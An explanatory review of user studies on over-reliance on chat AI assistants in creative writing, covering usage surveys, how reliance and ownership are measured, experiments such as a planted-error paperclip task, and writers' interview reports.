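# Over-reliance on conversational AI assistants in creative writing: what user studies have found and how it is measured

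## How people write with chat assistants and how researchers study it

A conversational AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that replies to typed messages using a large language model, which is software trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Most people use one through a chat interface, a single window that shows their messages and the replies in order. People use these assistants to write emails and essays, and many also use them to write stories. Some of these story writers complain that the assistant takes over. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software, examine this complaint as a form of over-reliance, defined provisionally as depending on the assistant in a way that leaves the writer worse off in some way.

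### How many people write fiction this way

The share of writers who use AI depends heavily on who is counted. For *A.I. and the Writing Profession*, Bernoff (2025) surveyed 291 fiction authors on behalf of a ghostwriting agency and found that 42% used AI at least sometimes, 23% used it daily, and 49% never used it. Newsletters and writers' associations distributed the questionnaire, and the people who answered cared enough about AI to do so, so authors at large may be less divided. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that a somewhat lower 33% of 258 published novelists surveyed in Britain in 2025 used AI in their writing process, mainly for "non-creative" tasks such as looking up information.

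About 82% of the AI users in Bernoff's sample brainstormed with AI, which the questionnaire described as a dialogue to generate ideas, but only 11% published AI text without significant editing. Writers who use AI have very different habits. One participant in *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) relied on Claude and ChatGPT "before, during, and after writing". Another, who had published several horror and science-fiction stories, used ChatGPT mainly for newsletters and biographies for freelance clients. The 12 creative writers who tested a story-writing tool in *Vistoria* (2025) had used language models for ideas, editing, description, world-building and imitating a style, and half used them every day.

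In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted ChatGPT messages by topic, using data running to mid-2025, and found that 1.4% involved writing fiction. Tutoring made up 10.2% of messages, or more than 260 million a day, so fiction would be about 35 million a day.

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that a far larger share, 34%, of 573,453 English-language conversations from 2023 and 2024 involved fiction. Their data come from WildChat, a free public chatbot that required no account and whose users agreed to have their conversations published. Just 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and when Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. They also defined fiction broadly, including role-play and erotica. Neither figure can be generalized to all chatbot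 users, but the records are valuable because they contain what people actually typed.

Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, classified more than 80% of the Claude conversations that produced creative writing as personal. The main kinds were fanfiction, world-building and poetry. Some AI-written fiction is also sold. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels and other genre-fiction ebooks released between January 2023 and March 2026. The software attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI in 20% of the books, and a smaller share in another 17%. It cannot show whether an author used a chat assistant or some other AI tool.

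### A short session

Suppose a hobbyist writing a ghost story set in a bus depot asks a chat assistant to describe a slightly frightening night mechanic in her fifties. The writer may or may not have pictured the mechanic before typing. The request sets the character's age, job and mood, and the model fills in the rest. Within seconds, the writer is reading a finished paragraph about a woman with a grey braid, a burn scar on one wrist and a habit of humming while she works.

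How much she writes herself depends on what she does next. She can copy the paragraph into her story unchanged, or keep only the humming and write the rest of the description in her own words. She can close the window without using any of it, because a paragraph she dislikes has shown her what she wanted. She can also ask for another version. Suppose she asks for a funnier mechanic. The program sends the model the earlier messages along with the new one, so the second version will probably keep the braid and the scar and add a joke. She pastes that version in, changes "grey" to "white", cuts the last sentence and goes back to the ghost in her story.

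Real sessions can run much longer, and users can divide the work quite differently. One WildChat user whom Gupta and colleagues followed returned to the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations. The first prompt they quote mentions a scarf that the heroine buys at a market. Forty-five minutes later, the scarf was magical and the user wanted dialogue. Nine days after that, the hero's car could travel through time and the heroine met both her parents when they were young. Judging by the prompts, this user decided the plot and left the sentences to the model, whereas the imaginary hobbyist also left a good part of the invention to it.

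### The parts of writing an assistant can take over

Researchers often describe such differences using a model of writing that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, explain it as four mental processes. Planning means generating ideas, organising them and setting goals. Translating means turning the ideas into sentences. Reviewing means judging and revising the text. Monitoring means keeping track of the writing as a whole and deciding when to switch from one process to another. Flower and Hayes did not think of these as stages, because a writer can go back to planning in the middle of a sentence.

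Other studies adapt the model to their purpose. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) counts the parts of planning and reviewing as separate processes, for a total of six, and uses them to determine what help a writer needs at a given moment. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) uses a later version by Hayes, from 2012, which treats physically getting words onto the page as a separate process. In that version, which fits a chat session well, a writer proposes ideas, translates them into language, transcribes the language and evaluates the result.

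An assistant can propose ideas, as the model did with the braid, the scar and the humming. It can also translate ideas into sentences, and in a chat window it nearly always does, even when the writer asks only for ideas. Transcribing matters too, because typing out a description gives the writer an occasion to change every word, whereas after pasting it the writer has to look for one. Evaluating is the job the assistant can share without taking it away from the writer. The hobbyist could ask for a critique of her paragraph, but she would still have to decide whether the critique was right, unless she simply told the model to apply it.

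Goal-setting can also shift towards the assistant. When Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, for an impression of the novelist Ben Lerner, it ended its reply by offering either a longer, novelistic paragraph or a short poetic fragment. A user who picks either option accepts a next step that the assistant suggested.

Studies differ on which of these jobs creative writers want to hand over. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) reports that earlier research found professional and creative writers typically want help with translating ideas into text and reviewing. Reza and colleagues interviewed 15 writers of various kinds and found that creative writers were especially keen to keep control over those two processes, while academics and others who write mainly for content cared more about controlling the planning. Bernoff's finding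 that 82% brainstorm with AI fits the interviews better. The findings may not conflict, since writers can want help with their sentences and still want final say over them, but 15 interviews are too few to settle the question.

### Interfaces that studies compare

Writers can use language models through several kinds of interface, including chat, and much of what researchers know about AI-assisted writing comes from studies of interfaces other than chat.

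The best-studied alternative to chat is the inline suggestion. As the writer types in an ordinary document, the program proposes the next few words or sentences at the cursor, usually in grey. She can accept them with a keystroke, edit them or keep typing. The suggestions appear without her asking, inside a sentence she has already begun, whereas in chat she has to stop and write a request, and the answer appears outside her story.

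Anchored comments appear in the margin, attached to a particular passage like an editor's notes, and the text does not change until the writer changes it. A canvas is an open workspace where she can arrange widgets, which are small objects such as a card listing a character's traits or a slider that makes a scene darker. A node graph shows scenes or ideas as boxes connected by lines. If the hobbyist wanted to keep both the frightening mechanic and the funny one in play, a node graph would show them as branches from the same point, while in a chat history the first would scroll out of sight above the second.

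Some tools combine several of these elements. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tool of the same name as a deliberate departure from chat. The tool has one view for writers who like to discover the story as they go and another for those who plan. The first shows the script and the writer's instructions. The second adds a plan that divides the story into scenes and the scenes into beats, each a few lines in which something dramatically significant happens. A writer can rewrite a line of dialogue directly, or change a character's backstory in the plan and have the model regenerate the lines.

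People behave differently with different tools, though it is often hard to tell why. Anthropic reports that the median Claude chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool built for long tasks that the model carries out largely by itself, the median session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt, although the requests were similar. But users chose which tool to use, and those who chose Claude Code may have wanted to delegate from the start.

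### Kinds of evidence

Interviews are the most direct way to find out what writing with an assistant is like. Researchers usually study the transcripts by thematic analysis, in which they label each passage with a short code, such as "rejected the idea" or "lost track of the plot", and then group the codes into themes. Because labelling takes judgement, two researchers often label the same material separately and calculate how much they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Gupta and colleagues scored 0.90 when they judged whether WildChat conversations asked for fiction, which is very high for a category with such unclear boundaries. Interviews show what can happen and how people explain it, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

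After writing, participants rate how much they agree with statements like "this story feels like mine", typically on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers can then compare average ratings across groups, but the ratings only measure what participants believe about their own work.

Logs record what writers do. A chat log keeps the prompts and replies, and a keystroke log keeps every insertion, deletion and paste in the document. Fabula saves a snapshot of the whole project at each new instruction, so Mirowski and colleagues can reconstruct how a story came about. For the hobbyist in the bus depot, the chat log would hold two requests and two replies, and the keystroke log one large paste and a couple of small edits. Neither log would show whether she had already pictured the mechanic before she asked.

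Researchers can study finished stories by comparing texts. The simplest method is to count the words or phrases that a story shares with the assistant's replies. A subtler method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers can use them to measure how similar a story is to the assistant's output, or how similar a group of stories are to one another.

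Researchers run experiments to test cause and effect. In a between-subjects experiment, they randomly assign each participant to one condition, such as writing with or without an assistant. In a within-subjects experiment, every participant works under every condition, so researchers can compare each person's results across conditions and need fewer participants. However, the first task can affect the second. A writer who has just seen an assistant's plot may still have it in mind when she writes alone, so researchers vary the order of the conditions.

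Most experiments are also short and somewhat artificial. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) gave participants ten minutes to write a story of about 350 to 450 words on one of two set topics. It required them to use a language model, so unlike the hobbyist, they could not decide against asking for its help.

Researchers normally report a p-value for an experiment, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions did not really differ. By convention, they call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value does not measure the size of the difference, and with enough participants even a trivial difference will be significant. Researchers measure size with an effect size, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

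*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), a randomised trial with essays that combined ratings with text comparison, shows why both p-values and effect sizes matter. Heavy users of the model rated their essays as less creative (p = 0.0385) and less in their own voice (p < 0.001), and in the embeddings the heavily AI-written essays formed a tight cluster apart from the human ones. Both rating differences are statistically significant, but if the two groups were roughly equal in size, the published test statistics give effect sizes (d) of about 0.5 for creativity and 1.4 for voice, making the difference in voice nearly three times as large. The comparison groups people by how heavily they used the model, and where they chose that themselves, some of the gap may come from differences between the writers.

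## What over-reliance means when a story has no correct answer

### The definition for decisions

Most research on over-reliance concerns decisions that have a right answer, such as diagnosing a disease. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives the usual definition, which is that people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice from an AI and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Reliance here means what people do, not what they think of the system, so someone can distrust an assistant and still rely on its answer because a deadline is close.

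Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used the standard measure. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. In most versions of the task, a simulated AI recommended a swap. On a quarter of the questions, the researchers made it name an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates instead of the right one. They measured over-reliance as the percentage of those questions on which participants followed the AI. When the suggestion came with a simple explanation, people removed the wrongly named ingredient 64% of the time. The figure fell to 48% with designs meant to make them think, for example by having them answer before they saw the suggestion.

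Some of those people would have picked the wrong ingredient without any help. On the same questions, participants working without the AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its suggestion and a simple explanation. This 41-percentage-point drop is better evidence of harm than the 64%. Buçinca and colleagues describe over-reliance as following a wrong suggestion when the person would have chosen better alone, but the standard measure includes every wrong suggestion people follow, whether or not they would have chosen better alone.

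### Why the measure fails for fiction

For the hobbyist's ghost story set in a bus depot, the assistant supplied a mechanic with a grey braid, a burn scar and a habit of humming. None of these details is a mistake, because there is no correct version of the mechanic to check them against. The mechanic could just as easily have a shaved head and never make a sound. The hobbyist may dislike the braid, but that is a judgement about the story she wants, and another writer could reasonably keep it.

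She also never accepts or rejects the AI's help in a single decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people can use parts of a reply and reject others, and that a model's influence can build up over many turns. An acceptance rate would therefore depend on whether researchers counted words, details or plot events. The five-word suggestion "the mechanic is the ghost" could determine more of the story than a pasted paragraph about her hair.

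Finding out what the writer would have done alone is no easier. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures meant to separate reliance from agreement. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. A person who guesses 100, sees 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway. Both measures require an answer given before the advice. A writer who asks the AI what the mechanic in her story looks like may not have an answer of her own, and if she does, dropping it may improve the story.

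Correctness still applies to parts of a story. A novel set in 1890 can contain an anachronism, and a character who died in chapter two can be alive in chapter five with no explanation. A writer who lets an assistant introduce such errors is over-relying on it in the ordinary sense. But most choices in a story have no correct answer, and the complaint that the assistant takes over is not about errors.

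### Standards that could replace correctness

When a story has no correct answer, it helps to separate what the assistant contributed from whether the contribution did harm. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) use "adoption" to mean incorporating AI output into a person's text, whether in wording, structure, meaning or sentiment. They reserve "overreliance" for contexts where harm has been demonstrated. Their experiment compared people's answers about a short story with an AI suggestion and measured only adoption.

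A writer relies on an assistant when she lets its output determine some part of what she writes, and this behaviour usually produces adoption. Over-reliance is reliance that leaves the writer worse off in some way, by a stated standard. Two people can agree on everything the hobbyist did and still disagree about whether she over-relied, because they are using different standards.

Welzel and Vincent give a non-exhaustive list of three conditions under which adoption becomes a concern. The writer may not know how far the AI has shaped the text. Adoption may go against the purpose of the task, as in an exam meant to test original reasoning. Or the text may misrepresent the writer's views. This last condition doesn't apply directly to fiction, because a novelist can give her narrator opinions that she detests. The nearest equivalent is probably a story that differs from the one she meant to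 write.

The writer's own aims are an obvious replacement for correctness. Ibrahim and colleagues propose something close to this for open-ended tasks, defining over-reliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. But aims can change during writing. A hobbyist might ask for a slightly frightening mechanic, read the first paragraph and then ask for a funnier one. She may have discovered what her story needed, or she may have drifted towards whatever the model made easy. Asking about her aims before and after the session would show that they had changed, but not whether the model was the reason, because writers change their minds without AI too.

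The proposed definition also lacks a comparison with unaided work. Ibrahim and colleagues define under-reliance as failing when only relying on the model would have brought success. For over-reliance, they require only that the person relied on the model and failed, so anyone who uses an assistant and writes a disappointing story over-relies, even if the story would have been worse without it. The definition would be better if it also required that the writer would have come closer to her aim with less help. This would restore the comparison used in decision tasks, though that comparison is difficult to make.

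Someone other than the writer may set the purpose of a writing task. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write a story of 250 to 350 words, half of them with a chat assistant. They told some participants to imagine a competition with thousands of entries and offered a bonus for originality, and told the rest to aim for an A in an introductory writing class and offered a bonus for technical quality. By most of the measures used, the stories written with AI resembled one another more than the unaided ones did. This similarity would be a serious drawback in the competition but would hardly matter in a class graded on organisation and technique. In a real class, the teacher also wants the student to learn, and a student who earned an A with a well-made story taken from the assistant would not have met that goal.

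**Awareness** is different, because not knowing about an influence is not obviously a loss in itself. Suppose the hobbyist forgets that the humming came from the model. If someone reminds her and she doesn't mind, it is hard to say what she has lost. If she is dismayed, she has lost something she was aiming for, and forgetting kept her from noticing. Awareness is probably best seen as something a writer needs to apply her other standards. It may not lead her to use the assistant less. Welzel and Vincent gave four students an editor that showed how closely their drafts matched the AI's text, and one student concluded from the display that he or she could rely on the AI more.

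**The quality of the text** is easier to study, since readers can rate stories without knowing how anyone wrote them. But if the model writes better than the hobbyist, her score rises with every paragraph she pastes, and by this standard she under-relies on the model whenever she writes a sentence herself. Better models would make over-reliance rarer by this standard, even if writers handed over more of the writing. Different aspects of quality can also conflict. The participants whom Jo and Raghavan rewarded for originality wrote stories that scored somewhat lower on technique.

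**Later skill** concerns a writer's abilities after many sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues use a separate term, overdependence, for a lasting pattern of substituting a system for one's own judgement and learning, and they note that it can arise without over-reliance on any particular occasion. A writer could be pleased with every story for a year and then find that she can no longer write dialogue unaided. Whether that harms her depends on whether she wants or needs to do so, so this standard also depends on her aims.

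### Suggestions that cannot be right

Some researchers still judge over-reliance by correctness, planting errors in tasks that are otherwise fairly open. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people a chat model whose answers contained plausible misinformation. The participants took a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, and the study defined over-reliance as how much the planted errors influenced their final answers. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the same idea to AI-assisted writing. Its participants reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts, and over-reliance meant failing to detect the errors in them. This approach works when the text contains something a researcher can mark as wrong. Liu and colleagues chose their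 tasks partly because the outcomes were clear and measurable.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used planted errors in a task much closer to creative work. It mainly examined personalisation, in which a chatbot adapts to what it knows about the user. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a language model for relationship advice. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that kept no information between sessions, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a survey they had filled in.

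After the last conversation, participants had to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip, in a modified version of the Alternate Uses task, which psychologists use to measure creativity. Anyone who got stuck could open an assistant window with suggestions that the researchers had prepared in advance. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. The researchers measured over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions in the submitted list. A language model counted them, matching uses by meaning so that reworded suggestions were included.

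Personalisation made no detectable difference to over-reliance. Compared with the group whose model kept no information, the summary group submitted 0.12 more impossible uses per person and the survey group 0.17 more (d = 0.05 and 0.07). Given the standard errors, a true difference much larger than half a suggestion is unlikely. The summary group did accept about 0.5 more plausible suggestions (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). Akbulut and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, but if it holds up, people may have become more willing to take the assistant's suggestions without becoming much worse at rejecting bad ones. All these results compare kinds of chatbot, so they do not show how much people over-rely on chatbots in general.

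The list of impossible uses is open to dispute. It includes replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised steel paperclip can do, and weighing down paper, which a paperclip can do if the paper is small and the air is still. A participant who submitted the compass needle may simply have known that it would work. Because answers were scored by meaning, the compass needle would also count against someone who thought of it without ever opening the assistant window.

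#### Reliance or indifference

The instructions allowed participants to copy as many suggestions as they liked without penalty, but the pay scheme discouraged listing impossible uses. The researchers offered $0.10 for each valid use and another $2 if every use on the list was valid, although they eventually paid everyone the full amount. By the researchers' classification, copying all 20 suggestions would earn $1, while copying only the ten plausible ones would earn $3. Someone whose other uses were all valid should have added a doubtful one only if at least 95% sure of it, because they could gain ten cents but lose two dollars.

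However, participants lost the $2 with their first impossible use, and further ones cost them nothing. Someone who submitted six therefore did not necessarily trust the assistant more than someone who submitted one.

Some participants may not have trusted the AI at all. At the study's rate of pay, $2 was worth six minutes of work, and this was the end of the fifth session in five days. A tired participant could paste in the whole list without believing that a paperclip can slice bread. Jo and Raghavan warn that in experiments without proper incentives, people may accept the first suggestion just to finish quickly. In their own studies, participants rewarded for originality copied less of the AI's text word for word but kept using the assistant, so the amount people copy depends partly on what they stand to gain. Liu and colleagues similarly criticize measures based on final answers because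 they cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance".

Researchers could test whether people copy impossible uses out of indifference by varying the bonus. If people do not care, a $20 bonus should make most of them stop copying. It should have much less effect if they copy because they believe the assistant, unless it prompts them to check.

#### What the paperclip task misses in a story

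A more basic problem for fiction is that a participant who copied all ten plausible uses and thought of nothing else would score zero for over-reliance. Yet writers who say that the assistant's ideas replace their own are mostly talking about suggestions good enough to use. The braid and the scar are usable suggestions like the router, not impossible ones like the sliced bread. Physical impossibility is also not a fault in a story. A paperclip that extends the wifi signal, another of the supposedly impossible uses, might work well in a story about a haunted bus depot.

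A version for fiction could plant suggestions that go against what the writer has said she wants. If the hobbyist told the researchers beforehand that the ghost must never speak, the assistant could offer her several good lines of dialogue for the ghost. Accepting them would not prove over-reliance, since she might have changed her mind for the better. But researchers could ask her whether she had noticed the conflict. They would still learn nothing about details she had no view on until the assistant suggested one.

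### Four hard cases

A professional novelist has finished a book and asks an assistant to write the back-cover blurb. She checks that it gives away nothing important and uses it almost unchanged. A measure based on shared wording would rate her as extremely dependent on the assistant. But she wanted a serviceable blurb and a free afternoon, and she got both. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that researchers across disciplines regard over-reliance as typically unintentional, which also counts against calling her over-reliant. The term would fit if the blurb misdescribed the book and she failed to notice.

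Hossain and Nawmi's *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) presents a questionnaire, tested on 382 American undergraduates, that sorts reliance into types by how much of the work the writer delegates and how much control she keeps. The novelist's reliance is probably "instrumental", meaning that she hands over a limited job and keeps the substantial thinking for herself. In "dependent" reliance, the writer outsources nearly everything, including the ideas. In the students' answers, critical evaluation of the AI's output and dependent reliance emerged as distinct factors, not as opposite ends of one scale. The types describe how people work, but deciding which of them are harmful in fiction requires a separate judgement.

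Suppose a beginner who has abandoned every story he ever started finishes one with an assistant that supplies most of the plot and many of the sentences. Hossain and Nawmi would presumably call him dependent. Under the definition used for decisions, he does not over-rely, because he would not have done better alone; he would have had no finished story. Judging him by his aims gives the same result if he wanted a story to read to his daughter, but may not if he wanted to learn to write. He could also have used an assistant that asked him questions and criticised his drafts. That might have helped him finish a rougher story that was more his own, and someone who thinks he over-relied is probably comparing what he did with that.

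A third writer asks for plot ideas and uses only one, that the mechanic died in the depot years ago. She then writes 3,000 words without consulting the assistant again. Hardly any of its wording survives, but she relied on it considerably, since the clues, the ending and perhaps the title all follow from its idea. It is much harder to say that she over-relied, because she knows where the idea came from, and writers have long taken plots from newspapers and friends. The argument that she did is strongest if she enters the story in a competition for originality, where the same model may have given other entrants the same twist.

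The last writer also copies nothing, but none of the ideas are his. At every step he asks the assistant for options, picks one and puts it into his own words. Hossain and Nawmi would call his reliance dependent if he accepts whatever it suggests. If he argues with the suggestions and combines them into something he can defend, his reliance is closer to the type they call "dialogic", in which the writer treats the tool as a conversation partner and keeps authorship of the result. The finished story might look the same in both cases.

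Whether a writer loses anything by getting a plot from an assistant depends partly on what he would have thought of without it. If he never has ideas for stories, he loses none. If ten minutes with a blank page would have given him a few, he loses those, probably without knowing it, and neither the story nor the chat log contains any sign of them. He may not mind if he mainly enjoys writing sentences and is happy to get his plots elsewhere, but if he wanted to make something up, he has handed over the part he cared about.

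## What writers report about engagement, control and ownership

A finished story shows little of what its writer was thinking while writing it, so many researchers ask the writer. The complaint that chat takes over the writing appears almost word for word in a study that asked eight people about their experience.

### A node graph against a chat window

Sood, Llano and McCormack (2025), in *Do Conversational Interfaces Limit Creativity?*, compared a chat interface with a node graph they built for writers. Each box in the graph holds text or a prompt, and a line between two boxes feeds the output of one into the other. A writer can connect a short storyline to one prompt that describes the hero and another that describes the villain, then change the storyline and run both prompts again. Both interfaces used the same small language model, with 7 billion parameters.

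The researchers recruited eight unpaid volunteers through writing groups on social media and among acquaintances. Four did no creative writing, three wrote as a hobby and one was a professional. Everyone wrote one piece with each interface, and half started with the graph. Some described a librarian looking for her missing brother and a general who had taken power in a coup, while others described a community in a rainforest and one in the Arctic.

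Afterwards, the participants rated each interface on four five-point scales, where higher numbers mean more agreement or greater ease. One participant, P4, had never used an AI tool before and could not use the graph, so Sood and colleagues give the averages with and without P4.

| | Graph, all eight | Chat, all eight | Graph, without P4 | Chat, without P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with completing the task | 3.63 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.57 |
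| Interaction significantly affected the answer | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.71 | 4.14 |
| Ease of use | 2.88 | 4.13 | 3.14 | 4.00 |
| Felt like collaborating | 3.38 | 3.50 | 3.71 | 3.43 |

Without participant P4, the graph scores higher than chat on everything except ease of use. Sood and colleagues call this preliminary evidence for the limits of chat but acknowledge that the differences are not statistically significant. The graph's largest lead, on whether the interaction affected the answer, is four scale points summed across the other seven participants. The two sets of averages imply that P4 gave the graph the lowest possible score on all four items and gave chat three 5s and a 4, so the exclusion greatly affects the comparison and also removes one of the people who liked chat most. It is reasonable to ask how the graph does among people who can operate it, but a writer choosing a tool also wants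 to know how likely she is to be unable to use it.

Sood and colleagues also asked the participants three open questions and sorted the answers into themes. One theme, over-reliance on the chat system, is based on two remarks. P8 wrote that "the conversational system was taking over the process, making me more reliant". P2 reported "engaging less with the system and asking more general questions than creative ideas".

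Only P8 mentions reliance. P2's comment could mean nearly the opposite, since a person who engages less with an assistant may also take less from it. Sood and colleagues think the chat format inclined P2 to ask questions instead of dealing with creative ideas. That complaint may well be justified, but it is about engagement, meaning the attention and thought a writer puts into the task. It doesn't establish reliance, because a writer can ask an assistant dull questions and then ignore the answers. Neither participant mentions a worse story or a lost skill, so it is unclear whether even P8 relied on the assistant too much.

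The closest rating item does not support the theme. Participants agreed equally for both interfaces that the interaction had significantly affected their answer, and with P4 excluded, they agreed more strongly for the graph interface. Sood and colleagues count a higher score as better performance, but someone worried about over-reliance could see it as a warning. The item does not distinguish between writers who copied the output and writers who used it to help them think. P3, for example, put AI text directly into both pieces.

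Sood and colleagues asked three open questions, and only one covered chat. In that one, they asked participants to compare their writing process across the two interfaces, for instance whether they had used AI text directly and which interface was more useful for ideas. In the other two, they asked what was useful and what was frustrating about the graph. P8 therefore complained about chat without being asked directly, which makes the remark more credible as P8's own view. But the silence of most of the others is hard to interpret, because they had no obvious place to criticise or praise chat. P6 and P7 praised it anyway, P6 for its detailed answers and P7 for being more effective than the graph.

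The study by Sood and colleagues shows that at least one person doing a small creative task felt a chat assistant take over, and did not report the same of another interface running the same model. It cannot show how common the feeling is. Even if the eight participants were a random sample of writers, one in eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. The study also does not show that P8 relied on chat more, because it reports no measure of how much each person copied. It cannot show that the chat format caused the feeling, because the graph interface differed in other ways, including a ready-made template for the task. Participants who knew the researchers may also have guessed which interface the researchers had built and favored it.

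### What the rating scales measure

P8's short remark touches on several things that researchers measure separately, and a writer can score high on one and low on another.

The usual measure of effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Who Thinks First?* (2026), a study of essay writing, used four of its items, on which participants rated how mentally demanding, rushed, laborious and frustrating the task was on a seven-point scale. These ratings don't show what the effort was spent on. P4 may have struggled hard with the graph without thinking about the story. A playwright who tried Fabula, Google DeepMind's story-writing tool, told Mirowski and colleagues that reviewing its versions took longer than writing a scene from scratch, but that effort went into judging the tool's ideas. Low ratings are just as ambiguous, because writing can also feel easy when the story is going well.

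Engagement is harder to measure. Mirowski and colleagues used the Creativity Support Index, in which people rate 12 statements from 1 to 10. The statements cover six qualities, including enjoyment, exploration and immersion. Writers also compare the qualities in 15 pairs, and the ones they care about more get more weight. One immersion item begins "I became so absorbed in the activity that I forgot about the AI system". A writer could agree with that after happily spending an hour reading the assistant's paragraphs and choosing between them. The index has no item on who came up with the ideas. Forgetting about the AI also raises the score, which is a problem for anyone studying whether writers notice its influence. Another item, on whether the result was worth the effort, can score well just because the writer put in very little.

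*Who Thinks First?* measured control by having participants rate the statement "I felt in control during the writing process". Such an item can blur two ideas that *Vibe Interventions* (2026) distinguishes. Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions, while autonomy is the experience of acting willingly, in a way one endorses, without outside pressure. A novelist who gladly hands her back-cover blurb to an assistant has plenty of autonomy but not much control over the wording. To measure her autonomy, a researcher would have to ask whether she wanted to work that way.

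People also mean different things by control. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, some participants felt in control because the suggestions were short, usually less than a paragraph, and left more of the writing to them. Another wanted to be able to give the assistant more instructions at once. The same question about control would therefore cover both the wish to write more and the wish to direct the assistant more. Answers also reflect only how writers feel, and a writer can feel in control while the assistant steers her towards its ideas.

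Psychological ownership is the feeling that a text is one's own, whether or not one legally owns it. According to *Vibe Interventions*, it can grow out of perceived control, intimate knowledge of the text and putting something of oneself into it. *Who Thinks First?* measured it with the statement "I would feel comfortable publishing this essay under my name". But comfort with publishing also depends on other things. For example, a student embarrassed by his own clumsy poem would score low even though he wrote every word, and a manager may happily sign a speech that someone else wrote.

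*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) uses a more detailed questionnaire. People rate the AI's effect on their sense of ownership, control and authorship on a scale from "diminished" through "preserved" to "augmented", separately for the idea, the style, the process and the final work. This suits fiction much better, because a writer who took her plot from an assistant but wrote every sentence herself could rate the idea and the style separately instead of averaging them into one score.

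In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 176 participants wrote an email without AI, then a business proposal and a cover letter with an AI editor that offered single sentences on request. With AI, their sense of ownership was between 0.85 and 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale. Their mental workload was also about 0.9 points lower, and the quality ratings were broadly similar, so measuring only workload and quality would have made the editor look like a clear success. Some of the drop in ownership may come from the tasks, because the unaided piece was always the email.

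Half of the participants received suggestions tailored to a sample of their earlier writing. The tailoring restored about 0.43 points of the ownership score, but it also raised the share of AI text in their writing by 5 percentage points. Writers may feel that a text is theirs because the assistant imitates them well, so a higher ownership score does not prove that they relied on it less.

Ownership ratings seem to capture more than what people think they should say. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) examined personal goals, not stories, and found that people felt less ownership of goals written by a language model. The ownership ratings also predicted whether people later acted on their goals. Labelling the goals as AI-generated may have lowered the ratings, a limitation noted in the paper. If the same pattern holds for fiction, writers who don't feel that a story is theirs would be less likely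 to finish it, but that would need its own test.

### What experienced writers say

Mirowski and colleagues heard from many more writers than Sood and colleagues did, and from more experienced ones. They interviewed 18 experts for an hour each and held three-hour sessions with 25, one of whom also gave an interview. In the sessions, the writers spent 90 minutes learning about Fabula and trying it, then filled in a survey and discussed the tool in a group. Most of the 42 worked in theatre, film or television, or taught in related fields, so their remarks are mainly about scripts.

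Participants disagreed about authorship. Some felt the result was theirs because they had edited it heavily. Others said the AI had written most of it, or felt it lacked an authorial voice. A television producer and screenwriter objected to a writer becoming "just a sort of arbiter of what is good or bad". Another participant wanted the tool "to help me write as opposed to writing it in my place". One worried about whether a story would still be their own if thousands of people with similar prompts could end up with the same one.

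Many participants were concerned about Fabula's effect on learning. A comedian and playwright was glad it had not existed when they were a child, because "I would have relied on it way too much". This is the closest any remark in the study comes to describing over-reliance, but it is about an imagined younger self rather than the session. Participants who taught drama asked how students would learn to work things out for themselves, and one said that certain writing skills improve only with practice. One suggested hiding parts of the tool from students, such as the characters' psychology, so that they would have to draw on their own experience. Another thought students should make that choice themselves. Several of the same people also thought Fabula could be very useful for teaching story structure.

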